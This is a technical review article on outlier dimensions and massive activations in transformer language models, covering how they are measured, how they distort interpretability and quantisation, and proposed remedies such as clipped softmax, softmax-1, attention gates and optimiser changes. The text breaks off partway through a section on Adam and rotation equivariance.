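# Preventing outlier dimensions in transformer training, and what it does for interpretability

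## What outlier dimensions are and why they trouble interpretability

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of a transformer's activations whose values are far larger than those of the other coordinates. Transformers are the neural networks behind most large language models. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each one. After training, a handful of these numbers are usually tens, hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes by studying its activations. Many of their tools rely on similarity, distance or variance, and a few huge numbers can dominate all of these.

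### The parts of a transformer involved

The residual stream is the vector that a transformer keeps for each token. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the stream, so H′ = H + F(H), where H is the stream before the layer, F is the layer's computation and H′ is the stream after it. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers work on each token separately. Because layers change the stream only by addition, a large value from an early layer stays there until a later layer adds its negative.

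An attention layer has several heads, each of which computes a query, a key and a value for every token. A head's output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values and d is the size of the head. Softmax turns a list of scores x into weights exp(xᵢ)/Σⱼexp(xⱼ). The weights are always positive and sum to 1, so a head cannot ignore all the tokens. In practice, many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, a token that carries little information, such as the first token or a full stop. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and similar models.

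Normalisation layers rescale each vector to keep its coordinates in a workable range. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, common in newer models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, √(Σxᵢ²/d), where d is the number of coordinates. In both cases, one huge coordinate makes the divisor larger, which shrinks all the other coordinates.

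The last factor is Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so parameters with small gradients move about as far per step as parameters with large ones. Adam does this separately for each entry in a weight matrix, so the effect depends on the coordinates in which the matrix is written.

### Two kinds of outlier

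*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reported outlier dimensions in BERT, an early language model from Google, and in several of its relatives. The researchers searched the learned scales and biases of the LayerNorm at the end of each layer. For most of the models, they flagged a coordinate if both its scale and its bias lay at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates qualified, numbers 308 and 381. Up to 95% of the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text had abnormally large values at the outlier coordinates. Setting the 48 LayerNorm weights for those two coordinates to zero raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing the weights for two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31.

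In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tracked outlier dimensions in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six coordinates. They affected about 75% of token positions. Removing the outlier coordinates raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600 to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

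*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a different phenomenon. A massive activation is a single number, at one coordinate of one token, with a magnitude above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median or more. LLaMA2-7B has at most four of them in a text. They occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and the largest measured about 2,600 against a median of 0.2. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. The model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text. Setting them to zero sent perplexity to infinity, while setting them to their average values left it unchanged at 5.47.

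Using a version of Dettmers's criteria, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. The separation is less clear in Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that its coordinates 1806 and 1423 both exceed 1,000 at the first token, and that coordinate 1423 is also large on most other tokens. A design can also remove massive activations and keep outlier dimensions. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI whose attention has learned sinks built in, they found no massive activations, but certain coordinates stayed large on every token.

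Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from treating massive activations and "channel-wise" outliers as the same thing. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) trace massive activations to early feed-forward layers and channel-wise outliers, which fill a coordinate across tokens, to the normalisation layers. They class Dettmers's outliers as channel-wise. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, class the same outliers as spikes at individual tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes extreme values at a single token position and cites Dettmers and colleagues for the trouble they cause. Raman and colleagues' classification better fits the criteria in *LLM.int8()* itself, which include a minimum share of positions.

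Studies also add to the confusion by using different thresholds and measuring different parts of the network. Kovaleva and colleagues saw BERT-base's outliers on nearly every token. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) studied the same model after some further training and found more than 97% of outliers at separator tokens, full stops and commas. Both findings can be true of one network, because the later study counted only values more than six standard deviations from the mean and measured the output of two late feed-forward layers, whereas the earlier one measured the output of LayerNorm.

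### Why no coordinate should be special

The basic architecture gives no reason to expect outlier dimensions. Suppose x is the residual stream at some token, and a layer takes in Wx and adds Vy back. For any rotation R, we can replace x by Rx, each input matrix W by WRᵀ and each output matrix V by RV. The layer then takes in WRᵀRx = Wx, as before, and adds back RVy, which is the old output rotated. The root mean square of x also stays the same, because a rotation preserves length. The rotated model therefore computes the same function in different coordinates.

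Normalisation layers are the exception, because their learned scales treat each coordinate separately and LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. This exception is smaller than it looks, because where normalisation comes just before a layer's weight matrix, as in most current models, one can multiply the scales into that matrix without changing what the model computes.

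Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this symmetry in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a model whose normalisation used a single scale for all coordinates, then rotated it as just described, and the test loss barely changed from about 3.02. Trained models still concentrate large values in a few coordinates, although this symmetry suggests that a large feature should spread over all of them, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each. Researchers call a basis privileged when its individual coordinates behave differently from randomly chosen directions. Something in training must break the symmetry, and Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimiser.

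### How to measure outliers

The simplest measure is the maximum absolute activation, the largest magnitude anywhere in the data. It says nothing about how many values are large.

Kurtosis, a measure of the whole distribution, is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution. Elhage and colleagues proposed it as a test for a privileged basis. If every feature points in a random direction, each coordinate is a sum of many normally distributed contributions, and the kurtosis of a token's vector should be about 3. They found far higher values in ordinary models, but almost exactly 3 after randomly rotating the same activations. A high value shows that the basis is privileged, but a value of 3 does not prove that it isn't, since the features themselves might happen to be normally distributed.

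Kurtosis figures from different papers are often not comparable because they are computed over different sets of values. The kurtosis of a vector of d numbers can't exceed about d, which it reaches when one number is huge and the rest are near zero. Bondarenko and colleagues report an average of 3,076 for an ordinary BERT-base, well above the limit of about 768 for a single token's vector, so they must have pooled values from many tokens. Elhage and colleagues computed kurtosis for each token and then averaged. A massive activation at one token in a thousand barely shifts that average, but it can dominate a pooled figure.

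The other two measures look at directions. PC1 share is the fraction of the activations' variance that lies along the first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. Outlier severity, from Simon and colleagues, is s = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖: the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of per-coordinate standard deviations. Rotating the coordinates changes neither of these ratios. (Simon and colleagues first apply LayerNorm to each token, which brings back a slight dependence on the coordinates.)

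PC1 share and s respond to different kinds of outlier. If a coordinate equals A on a fraction p of tokens and zero elsewhere, its mean is pA and its standard deviation is A√(p(1−p)), so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is √(p/(1−p)). This ratio is about 0.03 when A appears on one token in a thousand and about 32 when it appears on 999 in a thousand.

| Measure | Does a rotation change it? | Large, constant coordinate on every token | Massive activation at one token of a long text |
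|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum absolute activation | Yes | Rises | Rises |
| Kurtosis, averaged token by token | Yes | Rises | Hardly moves |
| Kurtosis, pooled over tokens | Yes | Rises | Rises |
| PC1 share | No | No effect | Rises |
| Outlier severity s | Hardly | Rises | Hardly moves, or falls |

Real outlier dimensions vary somewhat from token to token, so they can also raise PC1 share. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports PC1 shares of 70 to 99.9% in the middle layers of ten language models and traces them to massive activations. Leaving out the first token cut the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so the first token alone cannot explain the dominant direction in Qwen.

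### What goes wrong for interpretability

The damage from outlier dimensions is easiest to see in cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two activation vectors point the same way. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular and have a cosine of 0. If both gain a third coordinate of 10, their dot product becomes 100 and each has length √101, so the cosine rises to 100/101, or about 0.99, entirely because of the shared coordinate.

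*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that a single coordinate can dominate cosine similarity in real models. In the final layer of XLNet, a language model with 768 coordinates, one coordinate averaged 180.0, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two tokens with otherwise unrelated vectors would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, or about 0.01 without that coordinate. In the layer before, the measured average over random pairs of tokens was 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of it. Such a coordinate also distorts which pairs rank as most similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from the final layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones.

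The same coordinates had much less influence on XLNet's predictions than on its cosine similarities. Kovaleva's and Dettmers's groups both reported collapses, perhaps because they removed outliers throughout the network, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate in one late layer at a time. For similarity measures, at least, Timkey and van Schijndel had a simple fix, which was to subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation before comparing.

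Much current work uses a more elaborate tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is based on the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has coordinates by using overlapping directions. An SAE is a small network that maps an activation to a much longer list of features, sets all but a few of them to zero, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the active features' directions. In the common TopK design, only the k largest features stay active for each token. Ideally, each feature represents one interpretable concept. Some features are dead, meaning they never activate on any input, and they waste part of the list. Simon and colleagues link high rates of dead features to a large s, and Delisle and Tan find that a large PC1 share distorts the usual scores for SAEs.

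### Why most remedies come from quantisation

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) traces the interest in large activations to failures of low-precision inference. Quantisation stores numbers in few bits to save memory and computation. A common 8-bit scheme scales all values so that the largest magnitude becomes 127, then rounds them to whole numbers. Sun and colleagues measured a maximum of 2,622 in one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B. With that maximum, one step of the scale is about 20.6, so any value with a magnitude below 10.3 rounds to zero. The hundredth-largest value was 10.6, so only about a hundred numbers in the hidden state would stay nonzero.

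Massive activations are the extreme case, but the outliers Dettmers studied do similar harm. In his group's tests, this 8-bit scheme raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than a quantised model half its size. Their solution kept the outlier coordinates, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits and brought perplexity back to 12.45. It works around existing outliers, whereas preventive methods change the architecture or the optimiser so that large outliers do not form.

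Most of those methods have the same practical aim, and their evaluations reflect it. Bondarenko and colleagues report the maximum activation, the kurtosis, and perplexity before and after 8-bit quantisation. Qiu and colleagues report peak activations, training loss and accuracy after 4-bit quantisation. These results do not show whether an SAE trained on the changed model would find better features, and few researchers have tested that directly.

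Three competing explanations of the outliers have each led to different changes to training. Bondarenko and colleagues attribute them to attention heads learning to add almost nothing to the residual stream (a no-op), which softmax makes difficult. Elhage and colleagues attribute them to the Adam optimiser. Qiu and colleagues argue that the outliers are useful because, through the normalisation layers, they rescale everything else. Researchers also disagree about whether preventing outliers makes a model worse at its task, whether it makes the activations more uniform or merely moves the large direction to where kurtosis cannot detect it, and whether it makes models easier to decompose into interpretable parts.

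## The view that attention heads need a way to do nothing: changed softmax and gates

An attention head is useful for some tokens and not for others. For example, a head that matches closing brackets to opening ones has nothing to add at an ordinary noun. Bondarenko and colleagues argue that outliers are a side effect of how heads learn to add nothing. Softmax gives a head no direct way to do this, so heads learn an indirect way that requires very large activations. If they are right, a head with an easy way to add nothing should not need outliers. Researchers have tried three ways to provide one: a softmax that can reach exactly zero, a softmax whose weights can sum to less than 1, and a gate that can switch off a head's output.

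### Why doing nothing would need large activations

An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so it can do nothing only if its weighted average of the value vectors is close to zero. This happens when one token has a value vector near zero and receives almost all the weight. Separators and full stops suit this role because they occur in nearly every text and carry little information, so shrinking their value vectors does little harm. In their survey, Su and colleagues describe this part of the argument as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks.

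Outliers arise because the weights of all tokens other than the sink have to be tiny. If the sink's score exceeds the scores of n other tokens by a gap g, those tokens share a total weight of n·e^(−g)/(1 + n·e^(−g)). In a text of 128 tokens, a gap of 5 leaves them 46% of the weight, a gap of 10 leaves them 0.57%, and only an infinite gap would leave them exactly zero.

The scores depend on activations that have passed through a normalisation layer, which limits how far any coordinate can stand out. Suppose a vector has 768 coordinates, all of size 1 except for one larger one. RMSNorm turns a large coordinate of 10 into 9.4, 100 into 26.7, and 1,000 into 27.7, because no coordinate can exceed √768 (about 27.7) after normalisation. To stand out clearly after normalisation, a coordinate must therefore be far larger before it. Bondarenko and colleagues trace these large values to the output of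 the preceding feed-forward layer. BERT normalises after each addition to the residual stream, whereas most newer models normalise just before each layer, but the argument applies to both designs.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found a related mechanism in newer models. In Llama 2 7B, one feed-forward layer near the start creates the massive activations. For each affected coordinate, the layer's output is approximately λ(s·h)², where h is the normalised input, s is a fixed direction and λ is an unusually large number. Only tokens whose input points close to s receive an extreme value, and s is nearly the same for all affected coordinates, so they become extreme on the same tokens. The large values come from a feed-forward layer, as the no-op argument requires, but a single early layer supplies them to most of the later attention layers.

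The last step of the argument explains why the outliers keep growing. The derivative of a softmax weight yᵢ with respect to a score xⱼ is yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) if i = j and −yᵢyⱼ otherwise, and neither is ever exactly zero. Training therefore never stops widening the gap, and the outliers should keep growing as it continues. This is the weakest step, because the derivative shrinks along with the weight, and is below 0.001 for a token with a weight of 0.001. Adam's rescaling could keep such small gradients effective, in which case the optimiser would also be part of this explanation.

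### Evidence from trained networks

In BERT-base, the heads that Bondarenko and colleagues examined put nearly all their attention weight on separators, full stops and commas, the tokens where nearly all the outliers occur. These tokens had small values, so the heads' output was close to zero. In other examples, a head split its weight between separators and informative tokens, which produced a small, selective update.

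In a standard transformer, no coordinate of the residual stream belongs to a single head. Each head applies its own learned matrices to the whole vector, and another matrix mixes the heads' outputs before they return to the residual stream. Bondarenko and colleagues matched coordinate 180, where the outliers were most frequent, to the third head because it is in the third block of 64 coordinates. That match is therefore doubtful, but their evidence depends less on it because they found similar patterns in several heads.

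The same pattern appears outside text. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches. In one with 22 million parameters, Bondarenko and colleagues found most outliers on uninformative patches, often in the background. A head in the next layer gave most of its attention weight to those patches. These patches had smaller values than the others, though not as close to zero as in BERT. In *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization*, Wagner, Baumann and colleagues (2024) examined Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. A head in a late decoder layer put most of its attention weight on the token that requests a transcription, and that token's values were small.

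These observations show that sinks, small values and outliers occur together, but not that a need for no-ops causes them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on an artificial task in which each sequence has one trigger position, a single-layer softmax model can reach a low loss only by forming a strong sink at every non-trigger position. In the paper's experiment, a model with ReLU attention, which does not force the weights to sum to 1, was about as accurate and put almost no weight on the first token. This is good evidence that the sum-to-1 rule can produce sinks, though the model is far simpler than a language model and the result does not concern the size of activations.

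*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) also attributes attention sinks to softmax, but without assuming that heads need a no-op. In its simplified model of training, gradient descent pushes softmax towards putting all the weight on one token, the one that had the advantage at the start. If that is the first token, a sink forms there whether or not it is useful, and massive activations can arise from the same process. Changing softmax could remove the sinks under either explanation, so removing them this way doesn't show which explanation is right. Gates are a better test because they leave softmax unchanged.

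### Clipped softmax

The first remedy from Bondarenko and colleagues replaces softmax(x) with

clip((ζ − γ)·softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1), where ζ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 0.

Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights from the range 0 to 1 to the range γ to ζ, then cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A weight p becomes exactly zero when (ζ − γ)p + γ ≤ 0, which means p ≤ −γ/(ζ − γ). With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, the threshold is 0.03/1.03, or about 0.029. In a text of 128 tokens, the average weight is about 0.008, so a head that spreads its attention evenly outputs exactly zero, without needing a sink or a large gap between attention scores. A clipped weight also passes back no gradient, which removes the pressure to widen the gap further.

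Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch on books and English Wikipedia, with two random seeds for each setting. Clipped softmax with ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03 reduced the largest magnitude in the attention layers' outputs from 735 to 20 and the kurtosis from 3,076 to 80. Perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. Quantising to 8 bits raised perplexity to 1,294 in the ordinary model and to 4.55 in the clipped one.

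Setting the stretch parameters ζ to 1.03 and γ to 0 lets weights reach exactly 1 but not exactly 0, and it left the largest magnitude at 741. Only clipping at zero helped, as expected from the no-op argument. The largest magnitude fell as γ became more negative, from 407 at −0.005 to 198 at −0.01 and 39 at −0.015. The best value of γ varies with the length of the text.

Results for two other models were less clear. OPT-125M is a small language model designed by Meta in which, unlike in BERT, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. ViT-S/16 is a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. In the main results for both, Bondarenko and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one that had clipped softmax and a second change. For OPT, the second change was weight decay, a steady pull towards zero, on the learned scales of LayerNorm. For ViT, it was an extra LayerNorm just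 after the network converts image patches into vectors. Their detailed results include models with only the second change, which allow a fairer comparison.

| Model | Attention | Second change | Task performance | Largest magnitude | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Ordinary | None | Perplexity 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 |
| OPT-125M | Ordinary | Weight decay | Perplexity 15.96 | 88 | 2,080 |
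| OPT-125M | Clipped softmax | Weight decay | Perplexity 16.29 | 63 | 19,728 |
| ViT-S/16 | Ordinary | None | Accuracy 80.75% | 359 | 1,018 |
| ViT-S/16 | Ordinary | Extra LayerNorm | Accuracy 80.98% | 81 | 24.5 |
| ViT-S/16 | Clipped softmax | Extra LayerNorm | Accuracy 80.89% | 74 | 22.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | Clipped softmax | None | Accuracy 80.24% | 69 | 25.6 |

Clipped softmax failed in OPT. The largest magnitude fell, but mostly because of weight decay, and clipping raised kurtosis almost tenfold. Kurtosis rose steadily as the clipping became stronger. It can rise while the maximum falls because it depends on how extreme the outliers are relative to everything else. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for the failure. One possible factor is that the first token in OPT can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, which clipping leaves unchanged. Clipping therefore gives the first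 token no way to do nothing, although this does not explain why kurtosis rose.

In ViT, at least, a need for no-ops cannot be the whole explanation for outliers. Clipped softmax works on its own, but the extra LayerNorm alone works about as well, and the LayerNorm gives the heads no new way to perform a no-op. Bondarenko and colleagues had also noticed that distinct outliers appear just after the patch embedding, before any attention layer.

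### Softmax-1 and learned sinks

Soon after Bondarenko's paper appeared, Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed a simpler change. His essay, a blog post from July 2023, adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

softmax₁(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ)/(1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)).

Under softmax-1, the weights sum to less than 1, and the total approaches zero as all the scores become very negative. Under ordinary softmax, k tokens with equal scores receive 1/k each, however low the scores are. If 100 keys all have a score of −10, their total weight is 100% under ordinary softmax and 100·e^(−10)/(1 + 100·e^(−10)), or about 0.45%, under softmax-1. The ratio between any two weights is the same under both.

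Adding 1 to the denominator is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. Since exp(0) = 1, the token contributes 1 to the denominator and receives a weight of 1/(1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)), but it adds nothing to the output because its value vector is zero. Miller considered the name "ghostmax" for this reason. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) writes the imaginary token explicitly as a "null state". The paper uses the same formula again in a design where the model also computes softmax weights over the outputs of earlier layers.

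Miller rejected both of Bondarenko's remedies. He objected that clipped softmax has a zero gradient where it clips, which could leave a head stuck. This is only partly true, because a clipped token's score still affects the other weights through the denominator, so it receives some gradient as long as one weight remains above the threshold. All gradient through the scores disappears only when every weight falls below the threshold, as happens when a head spreads its attention evenly over a long text. Miller objected to gates because they add millions of parameters, but Bondarenko's simplest gate adds 780 per layer to BERT-base, or 9,360 in a model of 109 million.

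Softmax-1 removes the need for a real token to act as the sink, with a distinctive key and a tiny value, but it does not shrink the gap in scores that the no-op argument depends on. In the example above, the keys have to score 10 below the imaginary token, just as they would have to score 10 below a real sink with a value of zero. There is therefore reason to expect softmax-1 to remove the outliers that mark sink tokens, but less reason to expect it to remove others. Miller was "99.44% sure" that it would solve the outlier problem, but he ran no experiments.

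A later version makes the imaginary token's score adjustable. As *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes it, GPT-OSS replaces the 1 with e^s, where s is a learned number:

softmax_sink(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ)/(e^s + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)).

Setting s = 0 gives softmax-1. With s = 10, 100 keys at a score of 0 together receive 0.45% of the attention, the same as 100 keys at −10 under softmax-1. The model can therefore reach a no-op without very negative scores, but a token that the model should attend to now has to score well above 0. Because s is the same for every input, the activations still have to produce the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens.

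### Gates

A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. The number is usually a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), of a score z that the network computes from the current token. A score of −5 reduces the output to 0.7% of its size, whichever tokens the head attends to. The head can therefore output almost nothing without a sink, small values or a large gap between attention scores.

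Bondarenko and colleagues use one gate value for each head and token. In their simplest version, a head's gate computes a weighted sum of 64 coordinates of the token's vector, plus a bias. If the bias starts at a value that leaves the gates almost fully open, they have little effect, and if it starts at one that leaves them almost closed, the model performs worse.

Gates reduced outliers in OPT, where clipped softmax had failed. Without weight decay, a simple gate cut the largest magnitude from 340 to 36 and kurtosis from 1,778 to 59. With weight decay, the gated model had a largest magnitude of 8.7 and a kurtosis of 18.9. Perplexity fell in both cases, from 15.84 to about 15.5. In BERT, gates reduced outliers less than clipping did, and the best version had a kurtosis of 201. Gates were also less effective in a larger OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, where kurtosis fell from 2,756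 to 444 and the largest magnitude from 428 to 67. A kurtosis of 444 still indicates severe outliers, so gates may not work as well in large models as they did in the small one.

Wagner and colleagues applied the method to smaller copies of Whisper, which they trained to imitate the original. In the largest copy, gates cut kurtosis from 105 to 43 and the largest magnitude from 67 to 44. The reductions may be modest because each copy began with weights from the original Whisper, which already had outliers. In preliminary tests, a single gate shared by all heads worked better than one gate per head.

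Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Their preferred gate is elementwise, meaning it multiplies each of the 128 coordinates of a head's output by a separate number. If Y is the output and X the normalised residual stream of the current token, the gated output is Y ⊙ σ(XW), where W is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. The gate can therefore pass some coordinates and suppress others, whereas Bondarenko's gate scales them all equally.

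They compared more than 30 variants across a mixture-of-experts model and several dense models. In the mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward subnetworks, so only 2.54 billion of its 15 billion parameters were active for any token. It was trained on 400 billion tokens. The dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens.

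In the mixture-of-experts model, Qiu and colleagues tried elementwise gates at five positions. Perplexity fell from 6.026 without a gate to 5.761 with a gate on each head's output and to 5.820 with a gate on the values. Gates on the queries (5.981), on the keys (6.016) and after the matrix that combines the heads (6.017) lowered it much less. The best gate also raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.9% to 55.3%.

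Extra parameters do not explain the gain. The elementwise gate adds 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A gate with one number per head adds 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.792. For the dense models, the researchers narrowed the feed-forward layers to keep the total size constant. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the elementwise gate improved perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 and MMLU from 59.1% to 59.6%, a smaller gain than in the mixture-of-experts model.

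In the mixture-of-experts models, Qiu and colleagues also measured how much attention went to the first token, and the largest activation in the residual stream, averaged over layers. These measurements test the no-op argument more directly than the benchmark scores do.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Head output, elementwise | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
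| Head output, one number per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Head output, elementwise but shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Values, elementwise | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Head output, same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Head output, restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The last row is the most informative because its gate differs from the best one only in that it cannot close below one half. It left sinks and massive activations almost unchanged, so the best gate removes them because it can close. The gate that is the same for every input also did poorly, which makes sense because a head needs to do nothing for some tokens and not for others. The softmax is identical in every row, so these results are hard to reconcile with the view that sinks form purely through softmax dynamics.

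The size of the heads' output also supports this view. Its average magnitude is 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which is close to the value in the model without gates. The ungated model apparently reaches a similarly small output by relying on a sink.

The value gate cut the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require massive activations. This result would fit the no-op argument if the gate shrinks the first token's values directly. The head would still need somewhere to put its weight, but the residual stream would not need an extreme value to make that token's contribution small. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that some changes to normalisation also suppress massive activations and leave the sinks in place.

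No-ops account for only part of the gain in perplexity, since the gate that cannot close still produced nearly half of it. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to nonlinearity. In ordinary attention, only a weighted average separates the matrix that produces the values from the matrix that processes the head's output, so the two amount to a single linear map of limited rank. A gate between them makes the combination more expressive. Applying RMSNorm, which is also nonlinear, to each head's output lowered perplexity to 5.847 without a gate. A gated model can therefore have lower perplexity for reasons unrelated to its outliers.

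### The outliers that softmax-1 left behind

The main objection to the no-op argument comes from an experiment that removed sinks without removing outlier dimensions. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained two models of the GPT-2 design with 130 million parameters, one with ordinary softmax and one with softmax-1. Softmax-1 reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%, and reduced the share of token-head combinations in which the first token was the most attended from 53% to 2%. Performance did not suffer, but certain coordinates remained far larger than the rest at every position.

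Kaul and colleagues had first ruled out several other causes of the sinks. GPT-2 and Llama use different position encodings, activation functions and normalisation layers, and only Llama adds a special token at the start, but both develop a sink at the first token. This is the only token that every other token can attend to. When the researchers let the first ten tokens attend to one another freely, the sink moved to the fifth token. Softmax creates the need for a sink, but this result shows that visibility influences where it forms.

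They concluded that sinks and outlier activations are unrelated and need separate fixes. Because they calculated kurtosis and the largest activation separately for the first token and for all the others, their measurements suggest a narrower conclusion.

| Model | Softmax | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
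| GPT-2 design, 60M | Ordinary | 314 | 78 | 1,856 | 267 |
| GPT-2 design, 60M | Softmax-1 | 106 | 81 | 305 | 259 |
| GPT-2 design, 130M | Ordinary | 515 | 142 | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| GPT-2 design, 130M | Softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 1,134 | 968 |
| Llama 2 design, 130M | Ordinary | 435 | 170 | 4,623 | 1,627 |
| Llama 2 design, 130M | Softmax-1 | 208 | 181 | 1,340 | 1,229 |

In all three models, softmax-1 had a large effect on the first token and almost none on the others. In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the first token's largest activation fell by 84%, to only slightly above that of other tokens. Softmax-1 removed most of what set the first token apart but left the outlier dimensions that all tokens share. Sinks are therefore related to outliers, but mainly to massive activations at the sink. The remaining outlier dimensions must have another cause, and Kaul and colleagues attribute them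 to the optimiser. In the two GPT-2 models, using only their replacement for Adam, OrthoAdam, reduced the outliers on other tokens far more than those on the first. In the Llama 2 model, OrthoAdam alone made almost no difference.

GPT-OSS, with its learned version of softmax-1, shows the same division in a much larger model: it has outlier dimensions but no massive activations.

The two groups therefore largely measured different kinds of outlier. In BERT, almost all the values that Bondarenko and colleagues counted as outliers fell on the tokens that serve as sinks, and a few such tokens can dominate their pooled kurtosis. Kaul and colleagues calculated kurtosis within each token and averaged it over all positions after the first, which isolates outliers that occur throughout the text. A remedy for sinks should therefore do well on the first group's measures and poorly on the second's.

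However, BERT does not fit this division neatly. The seven outlier coordinates that Bondarenko and colleagues list for BERT-base include 308 and 381, the two that Kovaleva and colleagues had found to be abnormally large on nearly every token. The same coordinates can evidently be large everywhere and extreme at separators. Clipped softmax reduced the extremes, but Bondarenko and colleagues did not report separate figures for ordinary tokens, and the remaining kurtosis of 80 is far above the 3 of a normal distribution. Qiu and colleagues likewise report only the largest activation, which in a model with a strong sink mostly reflects the first token. A gated model with a largest activation of 94 could still have outlier dimensions on every token, at a smaller scale.

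## The view that Adam creates outliers, and optimisers that avoid them

Softmax-1 does not remove the coordinates that are large on every token, so they need another explanation. The leading candidate is the optimiser, Adam. It rescales each parameter separately, which could give the coordinates of the residual stream a special role that the architecture hardly gives them. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) notes that Adam has remained the standard optimiser for language models with only minor changes such as AdamW, so this explanation would cover nearly all of them. If this explanation is right, an optimiser that favours no coordinates should produce a model without outlier dimensions. Researchers have tried plain gradient descent, a version of Adam that works in random coordinates, and optimisers that act on whole weight matrices.

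### Why a rotation changes Adam and not gradient descent

Gradient descent changes the parameters θ by −η∇f(θ), where f is the loss, ∇f is its gradient and η is the learning rate. If we rotate the parameters by a matrix R, the gradient rotates with them and the step becomes −ηR∇f. Undoing the rotation gives the original step. The same is true of every later step, so training in rotated coordinates and then rotating back yields the same model. An optimiser with this property is called rotation-equivariant. Momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients, preserves the property because averaging rotated gradients gives the same result as rotating their average.

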